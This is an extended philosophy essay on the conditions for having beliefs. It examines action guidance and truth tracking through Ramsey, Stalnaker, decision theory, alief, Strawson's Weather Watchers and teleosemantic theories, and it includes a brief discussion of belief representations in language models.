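# Guiding Action and Tracking Truth: What It Takes for a System to Have Beliefs

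## Belief, its functional role, and the two requirements

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. In this sense the word implies neither faith nor doubt, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that the mug is on the desk or that it is the twenty-first century. Philosophers of mind want to know what makes an internal state of a person a belief, and whether animals and machines have states of the same kind. One long-standing answer is that a state is a belief because of what it does, which is to help guide its owner's actions and to vary with how things are in the world.

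Suppose a woman takes an umbrella on her way out because she thinks it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* uses a similar case to show that she must also believe the umbrella will keep the water off, and must want to stay dry. Wanting to stay dry is a desire, the attitude of wanting something to be so. A belief's content is what it represents as being so, in this case that it is raining. Different attitudes can have the same content. In an example from Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, someone can believe that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source or merely hope that it is. Philosophers call belief, desire and hope propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and what can be true or false. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition.

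Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number, from 0 for certainty that the content is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. If the woman has seen the rain through the window, her credence might be 0.98, and she takes the umbrella without thinking. If she has only heard something that could be rain or a neighbour's shower, her credence might be 0.4, and her decision then depends on how heavy the umbrella is and how much she minds a wet coat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers still dispute whether outright belief is a very high credence or a separate attitude. Either way, we still have to explain what makes a state a belief, including what makes 0.4 her degree of belief in rain rather than, say, a measure of how much she would like it to rain.

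### Functional role

A state's functional role consists of what typically causes it and what it typically causes, together with other states. Functionalists hold that this role makes a mental state the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief with a computer's hard drive. A cube is a cube because of its shape, but a device is a hard drive because of how it stores and returns data, whether it is made of steel or plastic and works by magnetism or laser. Similarly, the belief that it is raining could in principle be quite different physical states in a human brain, an octopus and a computer. Functionalism therefore allows very different systems to share a kind of state, but showing that a particular system has it requires finding a state that fills the role.

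The encyclopedia sets out four causal relations that philosophers have often taken to be typical of belief. Applied to the umbrella case they run roughly as follows:

- Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet whenever it rains, typically comes to believe that the streets are wet.
- Looking at rain in good light typically causes the belief that it is raining.
- Believing that an umbrella will keep her dry, and wanting to stay dry, typically causes a person to form the intention to take one, unless some contrary desire overrides.
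- Believing that it is raining typically leads a person to say so, in conditions that favour sincerity.

Beliefs arise from perception and inference and lead to intentions and assertions. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to spell out such relations, emphasized perception and action. This emphasis allows that creatures without speech could have beliefs. Dogs never assert anything, so a theorist who required assertion for belief would exclude them without examining them.

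### The map by which we steer

Frank Ramsey (1903–30), a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave this view of belief its best-known image when he described a belief as a "map by which we steer" in *General Propositions and Causality*. He wrote the paper in 1929, and his friend Richard Braithwaite prepared it for publication after Ramsey died the following January. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces the idea to the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that beliefs guide our actions.

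Ramsey compared beliefs to maps for a narrower purpose than later philosophers have. He wanted to know what people do when they accept a generalisation that covers endlessly many cases, such as that all ravens are black. He argued that such a belief cannot be a map, because if the map goes on for ever "we cannot take it in or steer by it". He concluded that the generalisation is a rule for judging, and that whoever accepts it will regard the next raven she meets as black. *The Next Swan*, an online essay on Ramsey, notes that he was also discussing only beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images, not habits such as an animal's avoidance of a food it has learned is harmful. Philosophers who apply the map to animals or machines therefore go further than Ramsey did.

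David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, came to the map by another route. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) he had explained a mental state mainly as a state of a person apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, argues that this cannot work for belief, because no belief has its own sort of behaviour. Two people may both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland and do entirely different things. Even on a quiz show, with a million dollars at stake, they may answer differently if one suspects a trick or thinks the money would corrupt her. The problem would be smaller if each belief had a central tendency that other states occasionally interfered with, but Godfrey-Smith finds none.

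A short late chapter of Armstrong's book already contained the material for a different view. There he compared perceptual beliefs, taken together, to a map of the believer's surroundings, and he treated other beliefs, such as those about Caesar, as extensions of the map. Armstrong (1973) developed the comparison in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, where he held that beliefs about particular matters of fact are structures in the believer's mind that represent or "map" reality, while general beliefs are dispositions. The comparison suits belief because a map does not by itself determine where its user goes. If we know only that a walker's map shows a bridge, we cannot tell whether he will cross it or avoid it. We also need to know the rest of the map and his destination.

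Godfrey-Smith points out that talk of a map may refer simply to everything a person believes, with her degrees of confidence, as opposed to what she wants. It may also refer literally to picture-like structures in her head. The literal reading is somewhat attractive because a person who learns that a mountain lies further north than she thought seems to revise many distances at once, as she would by redrawing a map. But it has trouble with inconsistent beliefs, which are hard to draw on a single map, and with indefinite ones, such as the belief that there are some lakes, of no particular number or location, east of the mountain. What the map image suggests about action and truth does not depend on the literal reading.

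Action guidance is the requirement that a belief help determine what the system does, in combination with its goals and other beliefs. A walker who leaves an excellent map at the bottom of his rucksack and follows his dog the whole way is not guided by the map. Similarly, if a state in the woman's head somehow stood for rain but did not affect whether she took the umbrella, what she said or what she went on to infer, it would not be her belief that it is raining.

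A belief must also track truth, meaning that the state must vary with whether its content is true, well enough and over the right range of cases. Error must still be possible. A map that puts a bridge a mile too far upstream is still a map of the valley, though it misrepresents the bridge. But a sheet of lines that would have looked the same whatever the valley was like is not a map of it, even if one of the lines happens to fall where the river runs. Similarly, the woman can mistake a garden sprinkler for rain and still have beliefs about the weather. If she were in the same state every day of her life, in drought and storm alike, it would be much less clear that the state was a belief about rain.

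Truth tracking is the more disputed requirement. In an earlier paper, "Truth and Probability", Ramsey proposed to praise or blame a habit of forming beliefs by how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth. This is a standard for good habits of belief, and some philosophers reject the further claim that a state must meet some such standard to be a belief at all. They point to delusions, which people may act on but which barely respond to evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two replies. One is to classify such states as a different kind of attitude. The other is to argue that they are still responsive to evidence, but that something else, such as the protection of a person's self-image, masks this responsiveness.

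### Three theories of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation that has that content and plays the role of belief. Jerry Fodor thought these representations were sentences in an inner language of thought, while others think they are more like maps. On this view, the woman's state guides action if the representation itself helps cause her to reach for the umbrella, and it tracks the truth if whether she has the representation depends reliably enough on whether it is raining.

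For dispositionalists, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act as though it is. More liberal versions add dispositions to think and feel accordingly, for example to be surprised by a dry street. Action guidance follows almost automatically from this definition, since the disposition to act is at least part of the belief. Truth tracking doesn't, because a definition that mentions only a belief's effects leaves out its causes, though a dispositionalist can still check whether a person's dispositions change with the weather.

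Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs that best make rational sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, for example, asks whether crediting the system with beliefs and desires reveals a pattern that a description of its physics or design would miss. If someone boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains both actions. On this view, the two requirements apply to the interpretation as a whole. The beliefs it assigns must make the system's actions reasonable given the desires it assigns, and they must fit what the system could have learned from its surroundings.

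The theories disagree about a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. If he turned out to lack the right sort of internal representations, a strict representationalist would have to deny that he believes a field goal is worth three points, while a dispositionalist or an interpretationist would see no reason to.

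### Having a belief and attributing one

A system can have a belief even if nobody is justified in attributing it to that system. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide this belief, so his neighbours had no grounds for attributing it to him. People can also have good grounds for attributing a belief and be mistaken, as when a passer-by sees the woman's umbrella under a grey sky and concludes that she expects rain, but she is returning the umbrella to a friend.

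Under interpretationism, the two questions are closely related but still distinct, because the pattern may exist even if nobody has observed enough of it. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, accept that incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a system equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. A representationalist would conclude only that the behaviour does not settle the matter and that one should look inside the system.

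### Language models

Language models are an obvious kind of system to look inside. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes how the usual kind works. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network transforms each token's list. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The numbers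 the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, whereas training fixes the network's parameters. In the first phase of training, developers feed the model the beginnings of a vast number of passages and adjust the parameters slightly each time to make the token that actually came next more probable. They then usually train the model further to answer as users want, for instance by having people rate its answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

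Herrmann and Levinstein choose to look for the action-guiding and truth-tracking aspects of belief in such a system because these matter most for practical purposes, such as detecting deception or checking whether the justification a model gives is faithful to the process that produced its answer. They set aside communicative intent, symbol grounding and reference. They ask whether a model distinguishes true claims from false ones in its computations, and whether this distinction helps determine its outputs. They propose to judge candidate states by their accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

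Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that every believer must have an internal representation of truth, and they note that many accounts of belief require none. They look for evidence in a model's activations because researchers with access to the model can read and alter any number in it, while offering bets, a standard way of finding out what people believe, works badly on a system that cannot receive a payout. They also want a representation that is useful to the people studying the model, so one that played a belief-like role but that nobody could easily interpret or measure would not meet their standards. A model could therefore fall short of those standards and still have states that guide its output and track the truth. Falling short would count more against attributing beliefs to the model than against its having them.

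## How a belief guides action

A belief produces behaviour only in combination with desires and other beliefs. The woman with the umbrella would leave it at home if she liked getting wet, even if she thought it was raining, and she might call a taxi if she thought the umbrella was broken. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm used this point to argue against philosophers who hoped to define each belief by the outward behaviour it disposes a person to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if such a philosopher says that anyone who believes it is raining is disposed to carry an umbrella, he is wrong about people who enjoy the rain. If he limits the claim to people who want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep water off, his definition contains a desire and another belief, which are the kinds of mental state he was trying to define in terms of behaviour.

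We rely on the same combination when we predict what people will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, you believe that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. You infer that he now believes she will be there and will presumably stay home. If he had been hoping to run into her, the same belief would lead him to go.

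Robert Stalnaker responded to this difficulty by defining belief and desire together. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes his 1984 formulation. A person believes that P if she is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever those are, if P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to do what would tend to bring P about if her beliefs, whatever those are, were true. The phrase "whatever those are" replaces the list of particular desires that Chisholm's opponent could not complete. The definition also allows for false beliefs. A man who wants milk and wrongly thinks there is some in the fridge opens the door, which would have got him milk if he had been right.

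Since each definition mentions the other attitude, we cannot apply either alone. We have to find a set of beliefs and a set of desires that together fit everything the person is disposed to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this test to programs that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town. Each program keeps a file of observations in English, and a language model uses the relevant sentences and a description of the program's goals to write a plan for the day. One program, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for its belief that P is a sentence in the file that means P. They add that on Stalnaker's view even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in a way that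 promotes its goals. Readers who find this too generous will want belief to require more than fitting behaviour.

### Expected utility

Stalnaker's definition treats belief as all or nothing. For beliefs that come in degrees, the usual account of how they guide action is expected utility theory. An act's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s)

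Decision theorists call the ways things might turn out states. A person's credence in a state s is p(s), and her utility u(A, s) is a number for how much she values the outcome of doing A in that state. The theory holds that she prefers whichever act has the higher total of p(s) × u(A, s) across all states.

Suppose the woman loses 1 unit of utility if she carries an umbrella, rain or no rain, because it is a nuisance, and 5 units if she gets wet. If she takes the umbrella, she loses 1 unit for certain. If she leaves it and her credence in rain is p, she loses 5p units on average. She therefore does better to carry it when 5p is greater than 1, which means when her credence exceeds 0.2. At a credence of 0.4, she would lose 2 units on average without an umbrella, so she should carry one if the nuisance loses her less than that.

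This calculation assumes she is sure the umbrella works. If she gives it only an even chance of opening, then her expected loss from carrying it is 1 plus half of 5p, and she should carry it only when her credence in rain exceeds 0.4. So a belief about the umbrella can double the credence in rain she needs before she carries it.

The formula also shows why it is hard to infer a belief from an act. Suppose one woman has credence 0.3 in rain and would lose 5 by getting wet, while her neighbour has credence 0.1 but is wearing a silk dress and would lose 20. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 1.5 for the first and 2 for the second. Both take their umbrellas, and an observer learns only that credence multiplied by loss is more than 1 for each of them. A heavier umbrella might distinguish them, since only the neighbour would take hers if carrying it meant a loss of 1.8. But if the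 neighbour would lose only 15 by getting wet, the product would be 1.5 for both women, and no choice about umbrellas would distinguish them.

### Ramsey's bets

One remedy is to hold the prize fixed. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the simplest version, in which we offer someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. If she chooses the first, she presumably thinks P is more likely, because the dollar is the same in both cases. We can then infer which proposition she has more confidence in, but not a numerical degree of confidence in either.

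In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey worked out how to get the number. He assumed that people act, at least roughly, to maximise expected utility. He knew that psychologists had given up this theory, but he thought it was close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, and he pointed out that Newtonian mechanics is still useful although we know it is false. Ramsey only sketched the procedure, and Elliott (2017) reconstructs it in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*. Suppose we want to find the woman's credence in rain, and can offer her a ticket to an indoor concert, a dinner, various smaller treats, or nothing.

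1. We find out what she prefers, both among the prizes and among gambles such as "the ticket if it rains, nothing if it doesn't". She likes the ticket best, then the dinner, and would rather have either than nothing.
2. We look for a proposition in which her credence is exactly one half. A coin toss is a good candidate if she does not care in itself how the coin lands. We offer her "the ticket if heads, nothing if tails" or "nothing if heads, the ticket if tails". If she thought heads more likely she would prefer the first gamble, so if she is indifferent her credence in heads is 0.5. The test depends on her preferring the ticket to nothing, because otherwise she would be indifferent whatever she thought of the coin.
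3. We use the coin to compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Then ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C). The halves cancel, and rearranging gives u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so she prefers A to B exactly as strongly as she prefers C to D.
4. We build a scale. We set nothing at 0 and the ticket at 10. A treat that she finds exactly as good as a coin toss for the ticket must be worth 5, and one as good as a coin toss for *that* treat must be worth 2.5. By dividing the scale more and more finely, we find that the dinner is worth 3. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the size of the unit are our choice, but the ratios between differences are not.
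5. We return to the rain. Suppose she is indifferent between the dinner for certain and "the ticket if it rains, nothing if it doesn't". Then 3 = 10p, and her credence in rain is 0.3. In general, if she finds B for certain exactly as good as "A if P, C if not P", her credence in P is (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

If the neighbour puts the same values on the prizes, she will take the dinner, because with a credence of 0.1 the gamble is worth only 1 to her. The two women, who behaved identically with their umbrellas, now choose differently.

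The second step needs a proposition whose truth the woman doesn't care about. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral, though the term has nothing to do with morality. Elliott illustrates the difficulty with a gamble whose prizes are a puppy and a kitten. If the outcome depends on whether puppies spread disease, the condition changes what the puppy is worth. Rain could do the same to the concert ticket if the concert were outdoors, so Ramsey required the description of each prize in the last step to include whether the proposition is true.

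Some philosophers doubt that any proposition is neutral. Sobel objected that even the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head matters to someone who has bet on it. Elliott answers that Ramsey compares possibilities that differ only in the number of hairs, with the bet's payout the same in each. But Ramsey could make sense of this comparison only because he assumed logical atomism, the theory that the world is made up of elementary facts that are independent of one another. Few philosophers now accept that theory, so Elliott proves new versions of Ramsey's result that don't require neutral propositions.

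Another worry is that the offers may change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who convinces his subject that he has "the power of the Almighty" and can deliver any outcome she chooses. Richard Jeffrey objected that convincing her of this would drastically change her beliefs before anyone had measured them. Ramsey himself had criticized a rival method because merely proposing a bet may alter a person's opinion. Bradley suggested asking her to choose *as if* the options were really available, without changing her other beliefs. This seems a reasonable repair, but the measurement then depends on how well people can follow the instruction.

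### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey's procedure works only for people whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. A representation theorem specifies a set of axioms and shows that if someone's preferences satisfy them, then there are credences and utilities such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Ramsey listed eight axioms without proving that they were enough to guarantee this. Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954.

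Some of Ramsey's axioms are plausible requirements of consistency. For example, someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. But no actual person could come close to satisfying some of the other axioms. One requires that for any two outcomes there is another whose value lies exactly halfway between them, so the person must have preferences over infinitely many outcomes.

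The theorem does not establish that anyone satisfies the axioms. Because it concerns only preferences, it also does not establish that a person who satisfies them has anything in her head corresponding to the credences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two interpretations of the theorem. For constructivists, a credence is only a convenient way of describing a pattern in someone's preferences. Realists think credences are psychological states that help cause the preferences, so the theorem gives us a way to measure them. Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" treats degrees of belief as part of a psychological theory, but in a short 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he instead interpreted probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

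Savage's theorem includes the kind of uniqueness clause a realist seems to need. If we assume that an outcome has the same utility for a person in every state, only one set of credences fits her preferences, and only one set of utilities does, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that this uniqueness depends on the assumption. Without it, we can multiply her credence in each state by any positive weight, rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide her utilities in that state by the same weight. Every act then has the same expected utility as before, apart from a constant factor, so she makes the same choices.

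The table does this for the woman whose credence in rain is 0.3, with a weight of 7 for rain and 3 for dry weather.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 |
| Credence × weight | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| New credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella: original | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella: new | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| Cost of leaving the umbrella: original | 5 | 0 |
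| Cost of leaving the umbrella: new | 5/7 | 0 |

Originally, taking the umbrella was a loss of 1 to her, and going without it was an average loss of 1.5. On the new figures the losses are about 0.24 and 0.36, in the same proportion. So she may think rain fairly unlikely, or she may think it as likely as not and care less about everything when it rains. Varying the prizes does not show which is true. On the new figures the ticket is worth 10/7 to her in the rain, and the dinner is worth 3/7 in the rain and 1 in dry weather. The dinner for certain and "the ticket if it rains" are then both worth 5/7, so she is still indifferent between them. The simple bet with a dollar has the same flaw, because a dollar may be worth more to her in one state than in the other.

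Baccelli points out that, since the weights are up to us, we could describe everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same credences, however differently they behave. We cannot even be sure what a person rules out. Someone who is certain that no volcano will erupt in her street today makes the same choices as someone who thinks one might but would not care what happened to her if it did. A person's choices reveal more about her desires. Within each state that she does not rule out, they still fix how she ranks the outcomes and how the gaps between them compare. Baccelli adds that stricter axioms of the same sort would not solve the problem, because no pattern of preferences among acts can express the assumption that utilities are the same in every state.

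He counts Ramsey's method among those affected. Ramsey does also have his subject rank whole courses of the world, some rainy and some dry, and a woman who cared less about everything in the rain might reveal it in that ranking. But she can choose between these courses in earnest only if she believes that the experimenter controls the weather, and then her credence in rain has probably changed since that morning.

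How much this matters depends on what we take a credence to be. Some alternative descriptions are harmless. Zynda pointed out in 2000 that we could replace every credence p with 9p + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1, and adjust the rule for combining credences with utilities so that all choices stay the same. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares this to measuring length on an unfamiliar scale. But no change of scale turns a woman who thinks dry weather more likely than rain into one who thinks them equally likely. The paper concludes that the state-dependent description is of a different psychology that produces the same choices. A constructivist would say that if the choices are the same, the two descriptions do not disagree about anything.

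The realist has the better case here, because choices are not the only evidence. If the woman has just read a forecast that put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and she usually trusts the forecast, 0.3 is a much more natural description of her credence than 0.5. How surprised she is when the rain starts would also be evidence. Such evidence about the causes and other effects of her state matters more where offers of prizes mean little, as with betting prompts given to language models. Action guidance requires that a credence and a utility jointly produce a choice, but it does not determine how much each contributes.

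### Reflex, habit and alief

Expected utility theory is about choices, and much of what people do is not chosen. A woman blinks when someone blows a puff of air at her eye, even if she knows the air is harmless and would win a prize for keeping her eye open. Whatever state makes her blink does not combine with her goals or beliefs, so it doesn't guide her action in the way a belief must.

Habits are more flexible than reflexes, but they can also continue without a belief to support them. During a power cut, a man might flick the light switch as he walks into the bathroom, even though he knows the light won't come on and has no other reason to flick it. Psychologists look for such habits in animals by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it.

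In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler argued that many such cases involve a distinct kind of mental state, which she called alief. One of her main examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. A visitor who steps onto it believes it is safe, or she would not have gone, yet she trembles. According to Gendler, she also has an alief, a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and urges that her surroundings set off automatically. Here it is roughly that she is very high up, that this is frightening and that she should get off. Reading about the strength of the glass may reinforce her belief but do little to weaken the alief.

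Her fear is not well explained by a small credence that the glass will break, weighted by how bad a fall would be. If that risk were large enough to matter to her, she would have stayed on solid ground, since the view is hardly worth a serious risk of death. Trembling also fails Stalnaker's test, because it would do nothing to satisfy her desire to live even if the glass were about to give way. Gripping the handrail is a harder case, because it might help. But a belief that the walkway is unsafe would explain little else about her behavior. She does not warn the people behind her or call her children back, and she would bet on getting across if someone offered her the chance.

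Not everyone thinks we need a new kind of state. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats a belief as an open-ended cluster of dispositions that we tend to associate with it, much like a personality trait. Nobody could list every way a smart person is disposed to think and act, or every disposition of someone who believes that the walkway is safe. The cluster includes dispositions to feel as well as to act and reason, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Schwitzgebel considers a being with only part of it a borderline case of a believer. On this view, the visitor falls somewhat short of fully believing that the walkway is safe.

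Gendler's description seems to me right for this case, though wrong for some others. The visitor's plans for the whole afternoon depend on the walkway being safe, and her fear affects only how she feels and moves while she is on it. The case is different for a man who sincerely says that flying is safer than driving but always drives, even when it takes him two days. His fear affects how he plans, and it is much less clear what he believes. Still, planning is not an infallible sign of belief, since people also plan around things they only imagine or accept for the sake of argument.

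### The Weather Watchers

The cases so far involve behaviour without the belief that would make sense of it. Galen Strawson described the opposite case in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they take a deep interest in the local weather. They may believe that it is about to rain and hope that it won't. But their bodies make them incapable of any behaviour, and Strawson stipulates that they do not even have dispositions to behave. If such creatures are possible, as he thinks, a belief need not guide outward action.

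The case of the Weather Watchers is meant to be harder than that of someone recently paralysed, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a standard objection to dispositional theories. A paralysed man who hears rain can't fetch an umbrella, but it is natural to say that he still has the disposition to fetch one and his injury prevents him from exercising it, just as salt in a sealed jar is still soluble. He is also in a kind of state that typically guides action in human beings. Neither point applies easily to the Weather Watchers, because neither they nor their ancestors ever had limbs or a way of controlling them.

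Defenders of the requirement can still appeal to dispositions that are never exercised. Perhaps a Weather Watcher would move under a shelter if it had legs. But almost anything would behave intelligently if we added enough to it. A stone would do so if we gave it a human brain and body, and this doesn't mean that it believes anything now. The appeal to dispositions works only if we keep the creature's present mind fixed and add only the means of carrying out its decisions. If its beliefs and desires would then produce sensible movements, there is some reason to think they were already fit to guide action. If we also had to give it a capacity to plan, most of the disposition would come from what we had added. Strawson's description leaves open which of these is true, though his stipulation that the creatures have no dispositions to behave would rule out the first.

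A better reply is that thinking includes things a creature does. A Weather Watcher that wants to know whether the rain will reach it by nightfall might turn its attention to the clouds in the west, recall how quickly the last storm arrived and work out an answer. Its beliefs, together with its goal, guide each of these steps. If such mental acts count as actions, then the Weather Watchers satisfy the requirement and lack only outward behaviour. But action must then include more than the betting Ramsey describes, since no one could offer a Weather Watcher a gamble and see what it chose.

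A defender of Strawson could revise the case again so that the creatures do not direct their thoughts, which merely occur to them. They would then perform no actions, even in this broader sense, and a strict version of the requirement would imply that they have no beliefs. That seems too strict if the thought that rain is coming still leads them to expect wet ground and lose hope of a clear evening. But if the thought changed nothing else that they expect, feel or conclude, it would be hard to see what made it a belief about the weather rather than a sentence that crossed their minds.

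## What it takes for a state to track the truth

A state that sends a woman to the umbrella stand will send her there whether or not it is raining. To track the truth, the state must also be connected to the rain, and philosophers have understood this connection in at least four ways. On one view, she is usually in the state when it is raining and usually not when it is dry. On a second, the state comes and goes with her evidence of rain, such as a wet window or a forecast. On a third, evolution or learning has given the state the function of registering rain. On a fourth, the connection is only that the state is correct if it is raining and mistaken if it isn't.

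Someone who responds well to her evidence about the weather is usually right about it. But suppose she moves in next door to a film studio that runs a rain machine most afternoons. She still responds to her evidence as well as anyone could, but she is wrong about the weather most days. Whether her state still tracks the truth depends on whether tracking means responding well to evidence or being reliably right.

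### Nozick's conditionals

Philosophers took the word "tracking" largely from Robert Nozick. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he held that a person knows that P if P is true, she believes it, and she also meets two conditions:

- If P were not true, she would not believe that P.
- If P were true, she would believe that P.

Someone who looks out of the window at the rain normally meets both conditions. On a dry day she would have seen a dry street and not believed it was raining, and if the rain had been a little lighter or heavier, she would still have believed it was. The condition about P being true may seem redundant when someone already believes P and is right, but Nozick added it for cases such as that of a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe he is floating in a tank. He would not believe this outside the tank. But the scientists could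 easily have chosen a different belief for him, and then he would have been in the tank without believing it, so he does not know that he is there.

These conditions on knowledge cannot also be conditions on belief. Suppose the woman mistakes a garden sprinkler for rain. According to the first conditional, if it were not raining, she would not believe that it was. But it isn't raining, and she does believe it, so the conditional is false in her case. The same is true of anyone who believes anything false, so if every belief had to satisfy this conditional, there could be no false beliefs.

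The conditionals would also rule out lucky true beliefs. A gambler is convinced that his horse will win, and it does. He would have been just as convinced if the horse were going to lose, so he did not know that it would win, but he still believed it. A workable requirement must therefore apply to how a state behaves over a range of cases and allow for failures in some of them.

### The frog and the pellet

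Fred Dretske tried to define tracking in terms of covariation. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that P only if, given the signal, P is certain. No signal can carry false information in this sense, so a theory of belief has to add something that allows beliefs to be false.

If a state represents whatever it covaries with, it is hard to explain how it could misrepresent anything. A frog catches flies by snapping at small dark things that move across its field of view, and in 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to such things. The frog also snaps at a small pellet that an experimenter sends past it. We would naturally say that it has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. But flies and pellets both produce the state, so it covaries with the presence of a fly or a pellet. If that is what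 the state represents, the frog has represented the pellet correctly.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because we can turn any apparent error into a truth by adding its cause to the belief's content with an "or". The woman who mistook a sprinkler for rain would then have correctly believed that there was rain or a sprinkler outside.

Dretske first answered that a state gets its content from what causes it while the animal or person is learning to use it. If something else causes the state later, that can count as an error. Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that a pellet would have caused the state during the learning period if one had come along, so even then the state covaried with flies or pellets rather than flies alone.

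Fodor's own answer was that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Sprinklers make the woman think of rain only because rain does. If rain stopped having this effect on her, sprinklers would too, but we could teach her to tell sprinklers from rain without changing how she responds to real rain. This answer works fairly well for her but less well for the frog, which can't tell a fly from a pellet of the right size. Fodor accepted that the frog's state is about small dark moving things, in which case a frog that eats a pellet isn't mistaken.

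### What a state is for

Dretske's later theory explains error by the fact that a thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north lies partly downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnet swims into deep water, away from the surface, where the oxygen is toxic to it. The magnet has the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacterium may swim upward and die. Its magnet has then failed to perform its function, and so has misrepresented where there is little oxygen.

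Dretske did not think the bacteria believe anything. According to the encyclopedia, he reserved belief for an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He thought how rich the set must be was a question of terminology. Learning mattered to him because it gives an individual's states functions that evolution did not. If a rat has a state that occurs with a certain tone, and that state comes to control the rat's lever-pressing because pressing after the tone has brought food, the state has acquired the function of indicating the tone.

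Ruth Millikan argues that a state's function depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her view the frog's state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Her theory does not require states to be reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because beavers kept the habit of diving thanks to the few times when there was something to escape from. A state with the function of being true could likewise be false most of the time, provided it was true often enough to be worth having. Whether evolution favours true beliefs over useful false ones is a separate question.

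David Papineau applied the same idea to beliefs and desires together. On his view, a belief's content is the circumstance in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires that motivate them. The man who opens the fridge for milk gets what he wants only if there is milk in it, so his state is the belief that there is milk in the fridge. A belief's role in guiding action therefore helps determine what would make it true.

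The main difficulty for these theories is that evolution often leaves the function unclear. Where frogs evolved, flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always occurred together, so natural selection would have produced the same frog whichever of them its state is for detecting. Karen Neander argued, against Millikan, that the function of the frog's visual system is to detect small dark moving things, because that is how it gets the frog food. The dispute seems hard to resolve in the frog's case because it does so little with the state. The more goals a state combines with, the more evidence we have about its content. For example, a person who believes there is a fly in the kitchen might swat it, open a window or cover the butter, and she would do none of these things because of a pellet.

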